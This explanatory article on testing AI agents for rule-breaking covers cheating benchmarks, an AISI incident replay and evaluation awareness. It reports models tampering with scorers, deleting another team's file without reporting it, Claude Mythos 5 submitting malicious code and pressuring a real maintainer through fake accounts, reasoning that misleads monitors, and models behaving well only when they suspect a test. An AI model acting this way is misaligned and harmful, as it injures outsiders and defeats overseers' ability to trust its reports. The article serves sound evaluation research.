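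The tester can also vary only the restriction. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 hacking challenges under three prompts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions, such as searching the internet for the solution, and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one challenge by cheating. Four models cheated more after being told not to. However, the study's 1,518 traces amount to one run per combination of model, challenge and prompt, so each of those four increases is based on 23 runs per prompt and could be due to chance.

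### What zero cases in 100 runs means

Serious misuse may be rare, and a short test can easily miss it. If a model breaks the rule in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no case in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a rate of 3% and 100 runs, this is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A result of zero in 100 is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. If an agent with that rate did 10,000 such jobs a day, it would break the rule 300 times a day. A handy approximation for the highest plausible rate is 3 ÷ n:

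| Runs without a single case | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Comparing versions is even harder. Suppose that in 100 runs each, the old version breaks the rule three times and the new one never does. If both versions were equally likely to break it, all three violations would still come from the old version one time in eight. Even with five violations, all five would come from the old version about 3% of the time.

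### Cheating on ordinary tasks

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

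The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model attempts every variant of a scenario five times. These are some of the scores for the 20 models, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
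| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table, but it might explain some of the gaps near the top. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would do 125 runs, and a score of 0.8% would mean cheating in a single run. The score is an average over the scenarios, so each one can add at most four percentage points. A score of 4.1% could come from occasional cheating in many scenarios or from cheating nearly every time in one.

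The two Gemini models differ in tier as well as generation, so the large gap between their scores may not be due to the newer generation alone. Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and Neon isn't a Flash model. Smaller models may cheat more because they fail more often at doing the task properly. Testing the Gemini 4 model in the Flash tier, or the earlier model in Neon's tier, would help separate the two effects.

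### Replaying a real incident

A more serious case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing how well models could attack simulated computer networks. The models had internet access, and their developers' cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

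In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Some of the challenges were faulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that their instructions prohibited the use of a network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions. An impossible task can fairly test whether a model obeys a restriction, but only if the tester knows the task is impossible and gives it to every version.

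AISI published its findings on October 23 in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a replay of the worst run. When a long run nears the limit on how much text a model can take in, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had ten models continue from it.

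The researchers first removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated characters. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet connection was live. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for 225 runs per model and 2,250 in total. Software with no internet access supplied the results of the tool calls, so the models' actions couldn't affect anyone.

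The ten models continued the attack in 42% of runs overall, counting preparation as well as actual attempts. Mythos 5 continued in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also continued frequently, but Opus 5.5 never did.

The researchers also questioned the models directly. With more than about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it attacked when it resumed the task from the same summary. Five other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, although for three of them it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Questioning these models without running them on the task could have falsely reassured a tester.

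Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favored completing tasks, but they didn't have the training data to check.

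Such reasoning can also mislead a grader that reads it. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. AISI's monitor may also miss some cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates from its monitoring as lower bounds.

### The same behavior in 100 scenarios

Every model in the replay inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had already begun to carry out. The replay therefore shows whether a model will stop an attack, which is different from whether it would start one. For a broader test, Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 invented scenarios. In each one, the model works on a hacking challenge with a permitted target, and a summary describes earlier failed attempts. This table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

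| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |

Newer models did not consistently misuse tools less. Among the Claude models, the misuse rate rose sharply with Mythos 5 and then fell to nearly zero, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose with each new model. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are the closest comparison between successive versions because they are in the same line, and the drop from 60% to 0.3% is far too large to be chance. The differences among the three later Claude models are too small to rank them.

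Opus 5.5 misused no tools in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true misuse rate of up to 1% if the runs were independent. However, the runs covered only 100 scenarios, each repeated three times. In the worst case, where all three runs of a scenario always give the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent runs, and the limit rises to 3%.

GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but apparently for a different reason. When it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, as it was for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. For the other five models, the reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles, so testers should look at why a model held back as well as how often. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the text limit and ended early.

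Each scenario had a fixed starting point, but Opus 5 simulated the environment during each run, so two runs of the same scenario could diverge for reasons unrelated to the model under test. Opus 5 also classified all the results, including its own. This is a weakness, though it could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and its successor.

Broader tests hadn't revealed how different Mythos 5 was, and before its release Anthropic had judged its behavior roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. A good result in one kind of situation also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's scenarios but cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs.

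### Better conduct, or recognition of the test?

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI and called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index. Anthropic and AISI used different methods, but both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models behaved this way far less.

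Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' good behavior. AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the first explanation, but both could be true.

A model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody would get hurt, and better if it thinks somebody is checking its conduct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, although AISI found in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that the model's reasoning sometimes classed such attacks as permitted.

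The newer Claude models may have behaved well because they suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, while the later models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues read traces from the replay and concluded that this suspicion may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models.

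The main evidence for better conduct is that later Claude models usually gave harm or scope as their reason for holding back. That evidence is the model's own account, which may not reflect what drove its choice. A stronger argument comes from the size of the drop. Suppose Opus 5 would attack as often as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognize the test, and never when it did. To get from 60% down to 1%, it would have to recognize the test in a share r of runs, where

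0.60 × (1 − r) = 0.01,

which gives r ≈ 98%. If Opus 5 recognized the test less often than that, something else must have improved too.

Stated suspicions can't settle the matter, because Anthropic reports that its models don't always put their awareness of being tested into words. Anthropic also looks for signs of that awareness inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts in Anthropic's own behavior tests where this awareness appeared to shape a choice. The share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5 recognized AISI's scenarios only 32% of the time, recognition alone would have lowered the rate from 60% to about 41%. AISI's scenarios may be easier to recognize than Anthropic's, so this at best suggests that recognition is a partial explanation.

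cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. One way to find out is to build two forms of each scenario, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and run both on the old and new versions. The restriction, the tools and the temptation should be the same in both forms. With invented figures, the possible results look like this:

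| Version | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% |
| New, if its conduct has improved | 1% | 1% |
| New, if it only recognizes tests | 1% | 60% |
| New, if both are true | 1% | 20% |

It is hard to make a scenario that passes for ordinary work. In earlier tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The tester should therefore ask each version afterwards what it thought the scenario was for. If the new version still identifies the "ordinary" form as a test, its low misuse rate on that form is not evidence of how it behaves in real use.

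It is easier to compare runs where the model says it suspects a test with runs where it doesn't, because the traces already exist, but some scenarios may both look more artificial and give the model less reason to misuse tools. A developer with access to the model's internals could instead suppress the signals associated with recognizing a test and run the scenario again. If misuse rises when those signals are suppressed, but not when the developer makes an unrelated internal change of similar size, then recognizing the test was probably reducing misuse.

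Records of real use offer another check because they show behavior outside a test. However, they may contain too few cases of a rare act, and models can also mistake real use for a simulation. OpenAI reported that a model treated its situation as a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. In another set of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

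### What happens once a scenario is public

Publishing a scenario lets other researchers check it and repeat it on new models, but the text can also end up in those models' training data. A later model may then recognize the scenario or have learned the approved response to it, without behaving any better in similar situations. This is a particular problem when comparing versions, because only the newer model finished training after the scenario was published.

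Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, so outsiders can't check whether an action it counted as cheating was a reasonable reading of unclear instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues published the instructions and edited summary from the replay, with sensitive details removed, but only two of the 100 starting points from the broader test.

A tester can do something similar by publishing part of a scenario set and keeping the rest private. If a new model behaves well on the published scenarios and badly on comparable private ones, it has probably learned the published ones. The tester should split the scenarios at random and make both groups large enough to compare. Two published scenarios out of 100 would be too few.

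Private scenarios can also become less useful as tests. The July incident received news coverage, so a future model's training data may include reports of an AI agent that used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer. The model may then recognize a similar situation in a scenario it has never seen. If the tester replaces the old scenarios, they should also run the new ones on a model from before the incident, to check that they elicit misuse as often as the old ones did.
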